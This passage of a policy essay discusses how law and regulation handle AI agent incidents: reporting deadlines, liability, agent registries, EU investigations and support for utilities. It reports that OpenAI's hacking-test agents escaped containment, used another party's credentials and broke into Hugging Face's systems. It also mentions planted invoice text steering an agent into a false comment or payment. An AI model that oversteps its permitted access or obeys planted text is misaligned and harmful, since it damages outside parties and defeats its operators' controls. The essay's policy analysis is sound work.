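Several of the practices address failures at OpenAI in July. Companies should restrict communication between agents to intended channels and confirm that containment works before they resume testing. Following the practices would slow testing, but the delay is probably worth it for tests of hacking ability.

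The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's rules or controls. An attacker's planted text counts as an instruction, so if hidden text in an invoice makes Ben's agent write a false comment, that isn't primarily a control incident, though it may still be a security incident. A firm that records only control incidents would therefore miss much of what can go wrong with deployed agents.

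In the TechRadar article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) objects that the practices leave victims "dangerously exposed". The practices do tell companies to coordinate with affected parties and to accept reports from outsiders. But a victim can't report an attack to the right company without knowing whose agents carried it out. Hugging Face learned whose agents had attacked it only on 20 July, a week after shutting them out.

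### Registering agents and paying for damage

A public register of agents could help with that problem if every agent had to show a number traceable to its operator. Services could also refuse agents without one. The closest existing rule is New York's register of large AI developers, which doesn't list individual agents.

A register of agents would be expensive to maintain, because firms already struggle to list their own agents and some exist for only a few minutes. It also wouldn't identify attackers, who could use someone else's credentials. OpenAI's test agents did that at Hugging Face, so a registration number might have led investigators to the wrong people. It would make more sense to register the organisations that run agents and have them sign their agents' requests. That would help trace honest mistakes, though not deliberate attacks.

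Liability rules decide who pays when an agent causes a loss. If planted text leads a firm's agent to send $40,000 to a thief, the firm could blame the company that sold the agent, which could blame the model's developer. According to dig.watch, it is unsettled who is responsible for an autonomous system's wrong decision.

American courts sometimes use a test that the judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A party is careless if it skips a precaution whose cost, B, is less than the chance of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

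B < P × L

Suppose Ben's firm could phone suppliers whenever their account numbers change, at a cost of $1,000 a year. Without those calls, it has a 5% chance each year of losing $40,000, an expected loss of $2,000. If the calls would prevent nearly all such losses, the firm is careless not to make them.

The agent's seller may have been careless too. In that case, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi offers a useful principle, which is to place the cost on whoever could have prevented the loss most cheaply. For the false payment, that is probably Ben's firm, which could have given the agent a token that didn't allow payments. For the Hugging Face breach, it is more likely OpenAI, which could have stopped the test after the June alert.

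Making developers pay for all damage would give them a strong reason to improve their safeguards. It would also make open models very risky to publish, since developers can't monitor what people do with downloaded copies. No settled rule applies to these cases yet, though Alabama's attorney general is investigating OpenAI over the July breach.

### Incident reports and outside auditors

Several US states have set rules that go beyond advice. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the California and New York rules below, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the audit requirement. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports the White House deadline.

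| Rule | Main duty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Report serious safety incidents within 15 days | In force since January |
| New York's RAISE Act | Report them within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Have an independent audit every year from 2028 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| White House accord | Form a safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December | Voluntary, accepted by six companies |

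The difference between a 15-day and a 72-hour reporting deadline could have mattered in July. OpenAI's staff traced an alert to agents moving through its network on 27 June. If that had counted as a reportable incident, a 72-hour deadline would have passed on 30 June, 11 days before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. A 15-day deadline would have passed on 12 July, the day after they entered. An early report might not have stopped the attack, but it would have given someone outside the company a chance to ask why the test was still running.

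If the clock instead started when OpenAI understood what had happened, the company would have met both deadlines, because it announced its agents' role the next day. Such deadlines do nothing about incidents companies haven't noticed, such as the one Anthropic missed for months, and may even give companies a reason not to look.

Audits could correct that, if auditors check whether a company's monitoring would catch an escaped agent. Six companies agreed to hire auditors: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. But minimum standards for their internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring, so the first auditors may have to start before they know what standards to apply. They will also depend on the companies for payment, a familiar problem in financial auditing.

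These rules cost large developers little. New York's law applies to those with annual revenue above $500 million, and the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of that revenue. Over-reporting could be a bigger problem, because a government office that receives hundreds of minor reports may overlook a serious one. The October guidance tells companies to agree in advance on how to score an incident's severity, which would help.

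### The planned European investigations

The European Commission can impose much larger penalties. Since August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web. By mid-October it had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, 2026). On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as this month over the break-ins by their test agents.

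It isn't clear whether the EU's AI Act applies to these tests. Some lawyers argue that its research exemption covers them, according to an October article in The Next Web. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions.

The companies could say that they meant the tests to be isolated, and that an accident shouldn't turn a laboratory test into a real-world one. The Commission could reply that the tests involved Hugging Face's servers, which are real-world systems. The exemption also fits OpenAI's unreleased research model better than it would fit a model already on sale.

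If the companies are right, a developer has the fewest legal duties while testing a model with reduced safeguards, when the model may be most dangerous. A ruling against them might lead developers to run fewer hacking tests or move them outside Europe, and some dangerous abilities could go unnoticed until release. A narrower reading could avoid both problems by exempting a test as long as it stays inside the laboratory.

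### A product law designed for human speed

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of software and connected products to assess risks, provide security updates, and report any flaw that attackers are actively exploiting. It doesn't require products to be free of flaws. The first report of an exploited flaw is due within 24 hours, with further reports at 72 hours and 14 days. The reporting duty began on 11 September 2026, and most other duties begin on 11 December 2027.

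The European Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act eleven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Mayoral-Vilches argues that attack agents have undermined four assumptions behind the law: that finding flaws takes scarce human skill, that a maker can know a product's exploitable flaws when it goes on sale, that exploitation is rare enough to notice, and that fixes keep up with discoveries.

Suppose the maker of Ben's finance system assesses it, finds no known exploitable flaw and puts it on sale. A week later, an agent finds the missing permission check. The product hasn't changed, so the maker doesn't need a new assessment, and the old one now falsely reassures customers. Mayoral-Vilches thinks the law can cope with more flaws, because it lets makers deal with the riskiest first, but not with the speed at which agents find them. He wants agents to check products continuously.

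He is right to criticize the single assessment, but he overstates how static the law is. Makers must keep testing their products and fix flaws "without delay" throughout the support period. Because that phrase sets no fixed deadline, regulators could expect faster fixes as attacks speed up. The reporting rule is harder to adapt because it depends on reliable evidence of an attack, and agents' traffic can look normal.

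Continuous checking would also cost more than a single assessment. Mayoral-Vilches's employer sells the kind of agent that would do it. A large software company could afford this more easily than a small maker of heating controls. Regulators could start by requiring continuous checking only for products that control access to many other systems, such as login services.

### Help for hospitals, utilities and open-source projects

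Rules don't help an organisation that can't afford to follow them. Galvin quotes Nadya Bliss, who co-wrote the National Academies' publication, as saying the early internet showed that, without the right incentives, security gets less attention than new capabilities.

A water company has too little reason to spend on security because its customers suffer most of the damage from an attack. Suppose a defence programme costs $200,000 a year and lowers the yearly chance of a serious attack from 10% to 4%.

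| Who counts the loss | Loss from one attack | Yearly saving from the programme |
|---|---|---|
| The water company | $1 million | $60,000 |
| The whole town | $10 million | $600,000 |

The company won't buy the programme, although the town would gain three times what it costs. This is the basic case for funding it with public money, or for a rule that makes the company buy it and recover the cost through water bills.

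Sharing a security team can also lower the cost. If 50 water companies shared a $2 million team, each would pay $40,000. If the team reduced each company's risk as much as a separate programme would, each company would save more than it paid, even without a subsidy. But the team would have access to 50 networks, so its credentials would need unusually strict limits.

On 8 October Anthropic (2026) began a programme that offers models, threat research and on-site engineers to defenders of power grids, water systems and transport networks. The engineers may be the most valuable part, because a small utility can qualify for the Defense tier of the verification programme but still need somebody to interpret the findings and install a fix without interrupting the water supply. Anthropic admits that Project Glasswing has not "achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

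The company also offers free, regular scans to open-source projects. Many of these projects already have more reported flaws than their maintainers can handle. Large companies could afford to fund the fixes, and volunteers shouldn't have to do this work in their free time. If reviewing and fixing a finding cost $1,000 on average, an invented but plausible figure, working through all of Anthropic's roughly 38,000 open-source findings would cost about $38 million.

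Governments can pay for some of this work too. The US National Science Foundation funds the development and security of open-source projects, including the protocols that agents use. Grants like these would do more good if they paid maintainers to review and release fixes, and if hospitals and utilities got money to install them.
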